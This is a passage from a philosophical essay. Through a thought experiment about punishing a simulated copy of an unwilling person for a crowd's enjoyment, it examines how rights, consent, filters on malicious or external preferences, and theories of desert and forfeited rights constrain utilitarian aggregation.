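Another approach is to drop the first condition and hope that people never have preferences like these. List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that this is not an easy escape for those who accept Philip Pettit's republican theory, which says that a person is free only if nobody has arbitrary power over her, even power they do not use. He argues that this kind of freedom runs into a version of Sen's paradox. The republican worry makes sense for P, because she doesn't have a right if she is safe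 only because the crowd happens to like her this year.

### Rights that people can trade

Allan Gibbard (1974) kept the Pareto principle and limited individual rights instead. He started from the idea that a person may use her rights or bargain them away. On his rule, she waives her right over a pair of options if, after she used it, other people's rights or unanimous preferences could lead society to an outcome she likes no better than the one she was trying to avoid.

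In the example, P could use her right to replace p with o, but Q could then use his right to replace o with q, which P likes even less than p. Gibbard's rule therefore treats her right as waived. Q keeps his right because he ranks o last, so using it cannot leave him with anything worse. Society then prefers q to o and p to q, the cycle disappears, and the organisers simulate P.

Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, called Sen's inconsistency "a disturbing feature of the social choice process in a free society". Gibbard's solution is a little disturbing too. P might well have agreed to this bargain, but the rule derives her waiver from her ranking without anyone asking her.

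It also gives the organisers a way to get P's right waived. When only o and p are available, as in the base case, the right stands. If the organisers then find a volunteer whom P would hate to see in her place, P's right counts as waived, although all that has changed is that they have found a way to put pressure on her. A court would scrutinise a contract obtained this way.

Jerry Kelly objected that, under Gibbard's definition, a person waives her right even if using it would leave her with something exactly as good as what she wanted to avoid. He proposed that she should waive it only if using it would leave her with something worse. However, Suzumura proved that no rule can honour the revised rights for every combination of preferences.

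### Rights as control over one's own moves

All of these proposals define a right by what society must prefer, given what the right-holder prefers. In a chapter with Wulf Gaertner and Prasanta Pattanaik, Suzumura uses an example about shirts, adapted from Gibbard, to argue that rights should not be defined this way.

Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. The first wants to match the second, and the second wants to be different. Neither knows what the other will wear. The first person's worst outcome is to wear white while the other wears blue, so he plays safe and picks blue. The second person's worst outcome is for both to wear blue, so he picks white.

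The first person would have preferred both of them to wear white, an outcome that differs from the actual one only in the colour of his own shirt. If Sen's condition makes him decisive over that pair of outcomes, society has violated his right. Yet he picked a shirt from his own wardrobe and nobody interfered, so he has no complaint about his rights even though he guessed wrong.

The alternative is to describe rights by a game form, which lists the moves open to each person and the outcome of each combination of moves. A person has a right if she may make any of her permitted moves and nobody may stop her. Her preferences are not part of the definition. Sen himself had noticed that how a choice comes about can matter. If someone who would always choose vegetarian food is given it without a choice, she gets what she wants, but her rights have still not been fully respected.

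Now let P and Q each decide whether to sign a release form. If both sign, the organisers simulate both, which P likes least. She therefore does better to refuse whether or not Q signs. Given that she refuses, Q signs, and the result is q. There is no cycle, because this procedure does not combine the two rights into a social ranking.

P and Q would still both prefer p. The conflict between rights and unanimity is now something like a prisoner's dilemma, where two people each make the choice that is better for them and end up with an outcome that both like less than another they could have reached. P and Q could try to avoid this with a contract in which P promises to sign if Q promises not to. The contract would need enforcing, because once Q has stayed out, P would do better to break her word and get o. But if they make the contract, P has at least agreed to something, which Gibbard's rule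 does not require.

### Nozick's answer to Sen

As Suzumura notes, these game-form accounts build on a few pages of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick replied to Sen that people exercise their rights first, which removes some options and fixes some features of the world. On this view, rights do not rank options. If society needs to choose among the options that are left, it can use any ranking.

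In Sen's example, P's refusal rules out p and Q's decision to appear rules out o, which leaves only q. In the base case, P's refusal rules out the punishment and leaves only the status quo. The 600,000 may still vote on which film to watch instead, but they have no vote on the punishment, and this would be true even if there were 600 million of them.

This provides the protection that P wanted from the Pareto principle, without a veto over vaccination programmes. A person who can remove an option only by exercising a right cannot block a change just because she dislikes it. However, society may end up with q when everyone prefers p. Nozick can reasonably accept that, since P and Q remain free to make a deal.

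### Breaking a constraint to prevent worse violations

A side constraint differs from the goal of minimising rights violations, which Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights". He gave the example of a mob that is killing and burning its way through part of a town, and that would calm down if someone were punished for a crime he did not commit. Anyone who wants to minimise violations has a reason to punish him, but a side constraint against punishing the innocent forbids it, even to prevent several worse crimes by other people.

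In a version with simulations, five studios are each about to simulate and punish a different unwilling person, and all five will cancel if a sixth studio punishes P's copy. Each punishment would cause 200,000 units of suffering, as in the base case, and violate one person's rights, so the five together would cause 1,000,000 units and violate five people's rights. The side constraint still forbids the sixth studio to punish P's copy.

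Critics find this paradoxical. If it is so terrible to simulate and punish someone against her will, why would it be wrong to ensure it happens once instead of five times? Nozick appeals to the separateness of persons. P has only one life, and she gets nothing in return for a sacrifice that benefits five strangers. This explains why sacrificing her would be serious, but it doesn't yet explain why letting the five suffer is less serious, since each of them also has only one life.

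Frances Kamm has a better answer, which is that the constraint reflects a status all six people share. If the studio could permissibly use P to save the five, then it would be permissible to use anyone this way, and everyone, including the five, would be less inviolable. Shelly Kagan replied that the constraint also makes everyone less "saveable", because it forbids others to do what would rescue them. It isn't obvious why inviolability should matter more than saveability.

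P's defenders do not need to win this argument to protect her in the base case. The punishment there would prevent no violations, so the organisers would commit one violation by going ahead and none by cancelling. Both the side constraint and the goal of minimising violations therefore forbid the punishment.

Many people who accept constraints think that they give way when enough is at stake, a possibility that Nozick left open. These people have to specify what the threshold measures. Suppose it measures total well-being, and a net gain of ten million units is enough to override P's right. The 600,000 enjoyers would fall well short of that, but eight billion would easily exceed it. P's right would then only raise the number of spectators needed to justify the punishment, and anyone who objected to outvoting her should also object to this.

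The threshold is better defined by terrible harms to particular people, such as deaths. An audience then can't meet it, however large it grows, because missing a show isn't a terrible harm to anyone. This approach borrows the idea of relevance from limited aggregation and has some of the same problems with cutoffs.

The enjoyers could also create a catastrophe by threatening to riot and kill a thousand people unless someone punishes P's copy. Someone who believes in thresholds may have to give in if there is really no way to stop the riot. But the reason would be to prevent the thousand deaths, and the crowd's pleasure would still add nothing to it. Giving in to one such threat would also invite others.

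### What counts as consent

How well a consent constraint protects P depends on what counts as lifting it. The clearest case is actual consent, as when Q reads the form, understands it and signs. His signature would be void if the organisers had threatened him or lied about what they planned to do. It also waives only his own right, so if his copy can suffer, the copy may have to consent too.

Tacit consent is agreement that a person gives by her conduct. If the chair of a meeting asks whether anyone objects and nobody speaks, the members have agreed. A. John Simmons argued that silence counts as consent only if people know that their consent is at issue, have enough time and a reasonable way to object, and would not suffer badly for objecting. When P put twenty years of her thoughts online, she could hardly have known that she was agreeing to be simulated and punished, though the organisers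 might say that she tacitly agreed. P has also now objected out loud, and an open refusal ends any tacit consent.

Hypothetical consent is what a person would agree to if asked. Doctors rely on it when a patient is in a coma. Suppose the patient is a musician who sings and plays the saxophone. A disease will destroy his voice unless he has an operation in which he would lose the fingers of his left hand. The surgeon should try to find out whether he cares more about singing or playing. Hypothetical consent has some authority here because it depends on what this patient cares about and because he can't answer for himself, whereas P can answer and has said no.

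Philosophers also use hypothetical consent more generally, asking what any rational or impartial person would agree to. John Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. The lottery argument for punishing P's copy is of this kind. Such arguments may show that an arrangement is fair, but they don't show that P has agreed to it in any sense, because they replace her actual motives with ones the philosopher has chosen.

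David Estlund's theory of normative consent challenges P's refusal more directly. Estlund noticed that people usually think agreement must meet certain standards to have any effect, so agreement at gunpoint is void. But they tend to assume that a refusal is always effective, however bad the reasons for it. He suggests that a refusal can also be void, and that in some cases where it would be wrong for someone to refuse, she is in the same position as if she had agreed.

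Estlund's main interest is authority, meaning the power to give people duties by telling them what to do. After a plane crash, a flight attendant who is organising help for the injured orders an able-bodied passenger to lend a hand. The passenger refuses, saying he doesn't accept her authority. His refusal is wrong, so on Estlund's view he has a duty to obey her anyway. This would be true even if she had never asked for his agreement, because he could not have blocked her authority by withholding it.

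Judith Thomson's objection to theories of hypothetical consent in general was that the imagined consent adds nothing to the justification, because whatever makes an arrangement worth agreeing to is already enough to justify it. Estlund answers that a requirement to consent can rest on further facts and still be part of the explanation. That seems logically right, though in the plane crash it's tempting to say that the passengers' injuries are the whole explanation.

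Even if a wrongful refusal is void, the organisers would struggle to show that P's refusal is wrongful because it deprives 600,000 people of a pleasure. It is very hard to believe that P has a duty to let people punish a copy of her for fun. People have no general duty to entertain others by accepting their own humiliation. In the base case the copy would also suffer terribly, so if anyone acted wrongly, it would be a person who agreed.

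Even a wrongful refusal might protect P. Estlund describes a neighbour who won't let someone into his yard to fetch their dog, just to annoy them. The neighbour behaves badly, but if the dog is safe and will soon come out, the owner may still have to stay outside. Sexual consent is a clearer case. A person can wrong her partner by withdrawing it out of spite, but the partner must still stop. Estlund suggests that people may have a stronger interest in controlling what others do to them than in avoiding duties to obey, though he admits that this distinction needs a deeper explanation. If it holds, P's refusal would protect her, because the organisers want to do something to her rather than tell her what to do.

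The idea is more persuasive when the stakes are higher. Suppose a simulation of P's brain that feels nothing would let doctors cure a disease that kills thousands, and she refuses because she dislikes one of the doctors. Her refusal seems wrong, and many people would think the doctors could go ahead without her consent. The crowd in the base case can't point to any comparable benefit.

### Is a simulation of P any of her business?

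The discussion so far assumes that P has a right over whether anyone simulates her. Suzumura's chapter on rights quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that there is "a circle around every individual human being" which no government should overstep. Sen's theorem and the game forms both take the circle's boundary as given, so neither determines whether it includes a computer program in someone else's building.

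The organisers could claim that the program is inside their own circle, because they own the computer and have not touched P's body or property. Novelists base characters on people who would rather they didn't, and protesters burn effigies of politicians without asking permission. If the organisers have a right to run what they like on their own machines, they are decisive over o and p, so P cannot be. A game form does not settle the matter either, because its rules could let P's refusal stop the program or let the organisers run it whatever she says.

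How the organisers built the model makes some difference. If they scanned P's brain while she was under anaesthetic, they wronged her before the program started. It is harder to say what they took from her if they worked only from what she had published.

But an accurate simulation of P's mind, unlike a novel or an effigy, would remember what P remembers, including things she has never told anyone. Whoever controls it could question it about her marriage or her passwords. Running it gives the organisers access to her private thoughts, much as copying her diary would, and they need her permission even if they promise not to use that access. This is a strong reason to put the simulation inside P's circle, whether or not the copy feels anything.

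The argument is weaker if the model is crude. A cartoon figure with P's face and a few of her catchphrases contains none of her secrets. She may hate it, and the law may give her some control over the commercial use of her likeness, but her right to stop it looks much closer to a politician's right to stop the burning of an effigy. If only a right of privacy protects P, the organisers can get round it by making the copy less accurate, though at some point it would be too unlike P to give the 600,000 what they wanted.

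If the simulation lies outside P's personal sphere, her position is weaker. Her objection is then an external preference, a wish about what other people do with their own computers. A rule that leaves out the crowd's external preferences might have to leave out hers too.

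## Leaving out preferences about other people

Nozick protects P by letting her refusal remove the punishment from the list of options. One could instead keep the vote or the sum, but leave out everything the crowd wants for P. This is utility-domain separation, which gives each person's preferences weight only over her own domain. The domain may be a territory, such as her own share of resources, or a subject, namely her own life. Separation by subject begins by splitting each person's utility in two:

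U = S + E

S is the part of a person's utility U that concerns her own life, and E is the part that concerns other people's lives. Ordinary utilitarianism adds up everyone's U, while separation adds up only everyone's S.

In the base case, an enjoyer's one unit comes from getting what she wants for P, so it belongs to E and her S is zero. Leaving out E removes all 600,000 of the enjoyers' units and leaves only the loss of 200,000. If P's wish that nobody copy her also belonged to E, a loss of 190,000 would remain, because the copy's suffering is part of its own life, so the punishment fails either way. Leaving out E also breaks the cycle in Sen's theorem, because it removes what P and Q want for each other.

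Utility often doesn't split as cleanly as the formula assumes. Someone who loves dancing with her husband cares about his evening as well as her own, and it is hard to say how much of her pleasure comes from each. The crowd raises a similar difficulty because their wish is about P, but the enjoyment is their own. Philosophers who have proposed filters disagree about which of these to remove.

### Leaving out hostile motives

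John Harsanyi's early work does not exclude preferences about other people. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he asked what someone would choose for society if she had an equal chance of being put in anyone's place, with that person's circumstances, attitudes and tastes. Someone who imagines being in the crowd must therefore imagine enjoying the punishment as the crowd does.

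Harsanyi added a filter in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He first replaces people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were calm. He then leaves out all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they are "true". P needs this second step because people may still have sadistic preferences when they are well informed.

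Harsanyi argues that our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy. Goodwill towards one person, however strong, can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. A malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", and his hostile preferences don't count towards social utility.

Harsanyi's example is persuasive for one sadist and one victim, but it doesn't establish the claim he needs, that goodwill gives me no reason at all to help the sadist. Goodwill might instead give me a small reason, which my sympathy for the victim easily outweighs. If so, 600,000 sadists might together give me enough reason to help them.

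Harsanyi also held that what is good for a person depends ultimately on that person's own wants. By that standard the punishment is good for the sadists, as Law thought. Harsanyi can still say that nobody owes them the punishment, but then social utility measures how far people get what they can fairly ask of each other, rather than how well everyone's life goes.

That would require a general account of what people can fairly ask for, and Harsanyi admits in his essay that he doesn't have one. He mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who thought we need to respect only people's legitimate interests, but notes that Nelson gave no clear test of legitimacy.

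By 1988 Harsanyi had gone further. Chang reports that he accepted Dworkin's view that utilitarians should leave out all external preferences, kind ones included.

### Does the crowd count someone twice?

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin starts from the idea that utilitarianism is attractive because it gives everyone's wishes equal weight. If external preferences count, P's prospects depend on what other people want for themselves and also on how much they like or respect her. Dworkin called this "a form of double counting".

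The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), which appears in Carlos Nino's anthology *Rights* (1992). In Dworkin's example, some people want a swimming pool to use, and some non-swimmers also support it. Hart argues that each person's preference counts only once, whether or not they swim. Double counting would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. Ignoring the non-swimmers, he says, would be undercounting.

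The charge fits the base case even less well. In the pool example, one person's preference supports what another wants for himself, but the enjoyers' preferences don't support anything P wants. Each enjoyer has one vote, as P does.

Hart thinks Dworkin's real complaint is that a hostile majority treats the people it defeats as inferior. But that complaint is about the content of the preferences, and many external preferences are not hostile. When England legalised homosexual relationships between men in 1967, the wishes of liberal heterosexuals may well have been decisive. Hart also denies that outvoting people always expresses contempt for them. The message may only be "You and your supporters are too few", in which case the losers can try to win more people over.

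That is less comforting to P. She could perhaps persuade some of the crowd to find her suffering less entertaining, but people shouldn't have to do that. Hart would probably agree, since he thinks basic freedoms need protecting on some ground other than equality.

Dworkin used his argument to support rights against majorities, and Hart points out that such rights would depend on how prejudiced people happen to be. If only 100,000 people enjoyed the punishment, their preferences would be outweighed even if they were counted, and P would apparently have no right against them. The argument also wouldn't help her against a rich man who punished her copy for his own amusement and never claimed that it increased the general welfare.

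Dworkin later explained that "double counting" was only meant to summarise his argument. In 1985 he restated it using the example of a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied, simply because they are Jews. Utilitarianism holds that everyone's preferences matter equally, so it implies that the Nazi's political theory is false. Dworkin concludes that a utilitarian can't treat the Nazi's wish as neutrally as a wish for ice cream.

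Chang doubts there is a contradiction. A utilitarian can think a theory false, try to talk people out of it, and still count what its believers want. If she had to ignore every preference based on a rival theory, she would also have to ignore those of John Rawls's followers. But Chang thinks counting such preferences would be awkward, because the utilitarian would sometimes make people's own lives worse to satisfy opinions she considers baseless.

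The argument also applies to few of the people in the base case, since someone who watches the punishment for a laugh need not hold any theory about what P deserves. Chang's own proposal covers her better. If the reason for adding up preferences is equal concern for everybody, one should leave out any wish based on unequal concern, even if it has no theory behind it.

### Laundering preferences

Robert Goodin calls this exclusion "laundering preferences". In his 1986 essay of that name, he looks for a way to justify it from within the practice of adding up preferences. According to Chang, he argues that choosing this method already commits us to views about which preferences can count. If we ask everyone what they want because we respect each of them, it would be odd to act on a wish that we treat one of them disrespectfully.

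Whether to leave out preferences about other people ("external preferences") depends on why we are adding up preferences. Someone who does it out of respect for persons has a reason to leave them out, but someone who does it because each satisfied preference makes somebody's life better, as Smart did with happiness, does not. Eric Rakowski objected that a utilitarian who leaves out external preferences abandons the idea behind the theory. Chang replies that Rakowski is right if the idea is that self-interested people would choose the theory without knowing their own desires. Such people would want malicious pleasures included in case they turned out to have some, as in the lottery argument for punishing P's copy. But a theory based on an impartial observer's equal concern for everyone could leave those pleasures out.

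### What if the enjoyment is felt?

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks a filter should remove only one of the two kinds of external preferences, which he calls minding and concerning in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999). A person minds about others if their fate makes her happier or unhappier. She is concerned about them if she wants their lives to go well or badly beyond any effect on her own happiness.

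Some economists told Ng that pure concern doesn't exist, because anyone who chooses to help others must be happier for it. He answers with a thought experiment in which the Devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. The first sends you to a paradise with a happiness of 1,000 trillion units and everybody else to hell. The second sends you to a paradise worth 999 trillion units and everybody else to a pleasant country. You will remember nothing afterwards, so guilt can't reduce your happiness. Ng thinks most people would press the second button, although it would leave them slightly less happy.

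He leaves concern for others out of the sum because including it counts some people's welfare more than once. Suppose a woman gives a man's welfare half the weight of her own, while he cares only about himself. In the first outcome, his welfare is 2 and hers is 7. In the second, his is 6 and hers is 2. Total welfare is higher in the first outcome, by 9 to 8. If we instead add up their overall preferences, her total is 7 + 1 in the first outcome and 2 + 3 in the second, while his stays at 2 and 6. The second outcome then ranks higher, by 11 to 10, because his welfare counts one and a half times and hers counts once.

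This answers Hart's question about what is counted twice. The non-swimmer's preference counts once, but if it is pure concern for the swimmer, the swimmer's welfare counts twice. The effect is worse when the concern is hostile. If the 600,000 will feel nothing, but each regards the copy's 190,000 units of suffering as worth one unit to herself, counting these wishes gives the copy's welfare a weight of 1 − 600,000/190,000, or about −2.2. Everyone still has one vote, as Hart would insist, but the copy's suffering now counts as a good, with more than twice the weight it would normally have as an evil. This is a better reason for Dworkin's conclusion than the one he gave.

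The double-counting objection doesn't apply to the distress people feel about what happens to others. Ng imagines drawing lots to decide which of two similar people has to die. One has no close friends, while the other has many relatives who love her. Most of us would hope the second survives, because her death would cause more suffering. The extra suffering is her relatives' own, so including it doesn't count her loss twice. Ng finds it absurd to ignore a mother's grief for her child because it is about somebody else, when that grief might be worse for her than starvation.

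If grief at another person's fate counts, then so does pleasure in it. The base case describes the 600,000 units as enjoyment, so they pass Ng's filter and the punishment goes ahead again. The total is 400,000, or 410,000 if P's own loss is only a frustrated wish that never makes her unhappy. If the crowd only wanted the punishment to happen and would feel nothing when it did, Ng would leave the wish out and the punishment would not go ahead. The organisers could change that result by letting the crowd watch, if people enjoyed it enough.

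Harsanyi's 1977 filter still blocks the punishment because it removes both malice and the pleasure that comes from it. The table compares the filters.

| Preference or feeling | Harsanyi, 1977 | Dworkin | Ng |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious spectator's enjoyment | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| A malicious wish, with no enjoyment | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| An incidental sadist's enjoyment | Counted | Depends on what is a "good" | Counted |
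| A friend's grief | Counted | Left out | Counted |
| A friend's concern, with no effect on her happiness | Counted | Left out | Left out |

Ng accepts the first row because he thinks that only happiness is good in itself. In support, he imagines advanced computers that have preferences but no feelings, and says their preferences clearly wouldn't matter morally. But someone can agree that preferences matter only when they affect feelings and still deny that every pleasant feeling matters. Ng allows that in practice we may have to ignore many external preferences that affect people's happiness, because counting them would be difficult or have bad side effects. This would protect P only as long as the side effects were bad enough.

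His theory also gives the organisers a good reason to fool the crowd with an actor if they can, since this would produce the same 600,000 units of enjoyment without the copy's suffering. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi objects to happiness theories in general because people want real achievements and real love, even if they could never detect the difference. The crowd may likewise want the punishment to be real. Spectators who would feel cheated by a convincing actor want something to happen to P's copy, and only they have an external preference in any strong sense. Those who would be just as content with the actor want a certain kind of evening, which is easy to provide without hurting anyone.

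### Losing the concern of friends and parents

Dworkin's filter, which Harsanyi later adopted, excludes kind preferences as well as malicious ones, and this can hurt P. In the earlier example, the firm's owners and staff would gain 200,001 units of ordinary personal benefit from staging the punishment. Suppose P has 50 friends who would each suffer 500 units of distress. If their 25,000 units count, the firm's gain is too small to justify the punishment. Leaving out all external preferences excludes both the crowd's enjoyment and the friends' distress, and the punishment is then justified by one unit.

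Leaving out the friends' preferences about P and her copy also leaves out a further harm, the friends' own distress and sleepless nights. The usual reply is that P and her copy already count for themselves. Ng's example shows that this justifies leaving out the friends' concern, but it doesn't justify ignoring their distress. Parents are an especially awkward case for Harsanyi, who cites their sacrifices as proof that people care about others' happiness and not just their own.

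One problem with keeping the kind preferences and dropping the hostile ones, as he did in 1977, is that kindness can be partial. Chang imagines a white man who is glad when black people succeed but gladder when white people do. He has no ill will towards anyone, yet if many people are like him, counting their sympathies will direct more benefits to white people. P has a milder version of this problem. If friends' distress counts, it is worse to punish a popular person than a lonely one, and organisers looking for a victim should choose somebody nobody will miss. Ng's lottery suggests that this is sometimes the right way to think about deaths, but it is harder to accept as a way of deciding whom to punish.

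Dworkin would also leave out a preference about one's own life if it depends on an external preference. For example, he would ignore an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang points out that a planner who followed this rule would ignore the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, and would have a reason to make them recycle less. Chang therefore counts moral beliefs when they shape what someone wants for her own life, but not when they are about how others should live. On his version, if a person finds the punishment disgusting, her wish not to see it on a public screen counts, but her wish that nobody else watch it does not.

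### Mixed motives and the wish for justice

People usually have more than one reason for wanting something. Dworkin's example is a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students. He may like the policy because it improves his own chances, because he despises black people, or both. A spectator might likewise attend the punishment both to see P's copy suffer and to enjoy the music and company. If a little over a third of each enjoyer's unit came from innocent sources, more than 200,000 units would remain after filtering, enough to outweigh the loss.

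That calculation overstates the gain from the punishment, since the organisers could provide the music and the company without it. Only enjoyment that people couldn't get in some harmless way should count. But this requires knowing what each person would have enjoyed instead, which can't be determined from a ballot paper.

Dworkin thought that in real politics it is often impossible to separate personal from external preferences. He therefore wanted rights to protect the freedoms that prejudice was most likely to threaten, while people could still vote for whatever they liked. For P, this would mean a rule against simulating people who refuse, which would apply whatever the crowd's motives were.

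Retribution makes motives even harder to judge. Wanting a wrongdoer to suffer may come from cruelty or from a sense of justice. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes how research on economic games similarly distinguishes punishing someone who has broken a social norm from making others worse off out of spite, envy or malice. Harsanyi's list includes resentment, which could belong on either side. A robbery victim may resent the robber and want only a fair sentence.

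In the base case P is innocent, so anyone who wants her punished for the sake of justice is mistaken. Harsanyi's first step would correct this mistake, because a fully informed person would no longer want the punishment. If P were guilty, a fully informed person could still want it, and whether Harsanyi's filter excluded that preference would depend on whether the motive was justice or malice. Spectators would then also have a reason to describe their malice as a love of justice.

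Dworkin avoids this by leaving out both motives, but he must then also leave out the sense of justice of people on P's side. If the 400,000 indifferent people came to think it an outrage to torment an innocent person's copy, their wish that it should stop would also be external, so it would not be counted. Some writers have proposed leaving out only preferences that deny people's equal worth. Rakowski thinks this is too narrow. Chang illustrates the point with the belief that homosexuality is immoral, which someone can hold without thinking that homosexual people are worth less than others. Similarly, a spectator might think that everyone matters equally and still find P's humiliation funny.

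### Where the filter comes from

All these filters depend on a moral judgement that doesn't come from the preferences. If people voted on whether to filter, the 600,000 would presumably vote against it and P would lose for the same reason as before, so someone has to adopt the filter before counting begins.

Harsanyi was aware of the difficulty in 1955. In a note to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he considers replacing people's preferences with the ones they ought to have by some ethical standard, and says this would deprive his assumptions of "most of their individualistic meaning". Leaving out malice is a smaller change of the same kind. The argument with the two coin tosses adds up whatever measure of each person's good one starts with, so it still works after filtering, but it can't justify the filter.

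Defenders can answer that adding up all preferences without filtering them also rests on moral judgements. Asking people what they want doesn't show that each of them should have equal weight, or that a large gain to many can make up for a loss to one. In their introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams observe that any moral principle requires people to ignore some kinds of information. Utilitarianism ignores who is doing what to whom, except as it affects the total. Someone who counts malicious pleasure at full value has therefore also taken a moral position, and owes P a reason for it.

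Sen and Williams also describe a view on which something matters only if somebody wants it, but how much it matters doesn't depend on how strongly people want it. Someone who holds this view can acknowledge what others want for P but give more weight to what she wants for herself. But the others' preferences still have some weight, so a large enough crowd can outweigh hers.

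## When the person to be punished is guilty

P has done nothing wrong in the base case, which makes her refusal easy to respect. But hardly any criminals agree to go to prison, so a rule that required consent would empty the prisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) describes abolitionists, who would welcome that result because they want to replace legal punishment rather than justify it. Anyone else who protects P with a consent constraint has to explain why it doesn't also protect a murderer.

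The obvious explanation is that the murderer is guilty and P isn't. Utilitarians have trouble saying why guilt should matter in itself. *Innocence Lost* (2017) quotes Bentham's view that punishment is "an evil, though necessary to prevent greater evils". If so, a guilty person's suffering is as bad as an innocent person's, and hurting either is right when it prevents enough harm.

### Framing an innocent man

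In 1963 H. J. McCloskey pressed this objection with a story that Smart retells in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. A small-town sheriff can prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people only by framing an innocent man and executing him. A utilitarian will reply that someone might find out, and that the damage to trust in the law would be worse than the riots, but the story can include excellent evidence that nobody will ever find out.

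Smart admitted that utilitarianism then requires the sheriff to frame the man. He objected only to McCloskey's remark that Smart was "happy" to accept this. He wasn't happy with the alternative either, since it means letting hundreds of people die painfully.

Sprigge (1965), in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, answered that such examples are often fanciful, which makes them much less convincing. He added that utilitarianism could not criticise ordinary morality if the two never conflicted. Neither point answers McCloskey's main claim, though both are fair. McCloskey (1965), in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, accepts that people's happiness is relevant to which punishments we should inflict. But he argues that justice is the more basic question, and that we have to know whether a punishment is just before we can know whether it is permissible.

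The sheriff has a much better excuse than the organisers in the base case, because he would save hundreds of lives, while they would save 600,000 people from missing a show. Someone could therefore side with P and still think that the sheriff should frame the man. This position is harder to hold under Smart's principle, which treats deaths and missed pleasures as different amounts of the same thing. If the riot would kill only one person, then one innocent person would die whatever the sheriff did. If the townspeople would enjoy the hanging, and nothing else differed, Smart's principle would imply that their enjoyment made it right.

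### Telishment

Rawls had already suggested in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) how a utilitarian might deal with such cases. He distinguishes justifying a practice from justifying an action within it. If a boy asks his father why J is in jail, the answer is that J robbed a bank. If he asks why people put each other in jail at all, the answer is that it protects everyone. A judge looks back at what J did, while a legislator looks ahead to what a system of rules will achieve. The legislator uses utilitarian reasons to choose the rules, but those reasons don't permit a judge to convict whomever he likes.

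E. F. Carritt objected that a utilitarian should hang an innocent man as an example if a very cruel crime became common and nobody could catch the criminals. Rawls asks who would have the authority to do this. He imagines an institution called "telishment", in which senior judges may arrange for a court to condemn an innocent man whenever they think it would benefit society. They may do this only during a wave of similar crimes, and they must consult the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of the legislature.

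These officials would be very hard to keep in check, since their work depends on deceiving the public. Citizens would not know whether a convict was guilty, whether to feel sorry for him, or whether they would be next. Punishment also works a little like a price, and people can't learn what to avoid from prices that change at random. Rawls concludes that a utilitarian is very unlikely to succeed in justifying telishment.

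Punishing P's copy differs from telishment because it requires no deception. The organisers can admit that P is innocent, so people could still trust the courts. But Rawls is right that we should ask what institution would do this. An institution that punished a copy of whomever the majority chose would probably go on to punish copies of other people.

Suppose the institution carries out one punishment a year for fifty years, each with the same gains and losses as in the base case, and everyone is equally likely to be chosen. Each person then has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being the victim over that period. As in the lottery argument, each person's expected gain from each punishment is 0.4 units, so the institution increases total well-being unless the fear of living under it reduces each person's well-being by more than 20 units over the fifty years.

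People might well be that frightened, but they might not. Smart reports that McCloskey thought utilitarians can't escape the problem by judging rules instead of actions, because an unjust system of punishment could be more useful than a just one. One question in an MIT OpenCourseWare class handout is whether utilitarian considerations would "definitely" lead us to reject telishment. They probably would, but this isn't certain.

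Rawls also defines punishment as legal authorities depriving someone of a citizen's normal rights because she broke a law. The law must already have been in force and have specified the penalty, and a fair trial must have established that she broke it. By this definition nobody can punish the innocent P, although they can still hurt her. Rawls doesn't think a definition settles whether hurting her is wrong. But his conditions match what most people expect of a punishment, and none of them concerns how many people want the person punished.

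### What P deserves and what she has forfeited

Suppose that P kidnapped a man and tortured him for a week, and that a court has convicted her. Suppose also, for the moment, that her copy shares her guilt.

According to retributivism, wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to what they did. As Rawls states the view, it is better that a wrongdoer suffers punishment than that he doesn't, whatever the consequences. What P deserves therefore depends on what she did to her victim. She would not deserve more if the whole country hated her, or less if 600,000 people adored her and wanted her freed. She would still get what she deserved if she served her sentence in an empty building and nobody enjoyed it.

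Even if P deserves to suffer, that doesn't show that anyone may make her suffer. Christopher Heath Wellman, who defended a theory of forfeited rights in 2012 and expanded it in *Rights Forfeiture and Punishment* (2017), thinks most theories go wrong here. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that no purpose can make punishment permissible, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution. A theory has to explain why harsh treatment doesn't violate the offender's rights. The Freedom Center's *Visiting Fellow Spotlight* describes his view that punishment is permissible if and only if the wrongdoer has forfeited her rights against it by culpably violating, or trying to violate, other people's rights.

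This explains why a consent constraint can protect the innocent P but not the torturer. Her refusal would have mattered if she still had the right, but she lost it through what she did.

It is less clear who may then punish her. If P has lost her right, a firm that sells tickets seems to wrong her no more than a prison does. *The Unilateral Authority Theory of Punishment* describes a narrower change. When a wrongdoer disregards her victim's authority over his own rights, the victim no longer has to respect her authority over hers. On that view, the man P tortured has a standing to punish her that 600,000 strangers lack. Whichever view is right, the size of the crowd makes no difference. If anyone may punish P, a single spectator may, and if only her victim or the state may, a crowd of any size may not.

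Forfeiture must also have limits, because a pickpocket doesn't lose his right not to be killed. Rosebury thinks that talk of forfeited rights adds little to other justifications of punishment, but that it usefully conveys that an offender can't reasonably complain when others violate the rights he violated. This suggests a rough limit, since P, who tortured someone for a week, could still reasonably complain if the organisers tortured her copy for a year.

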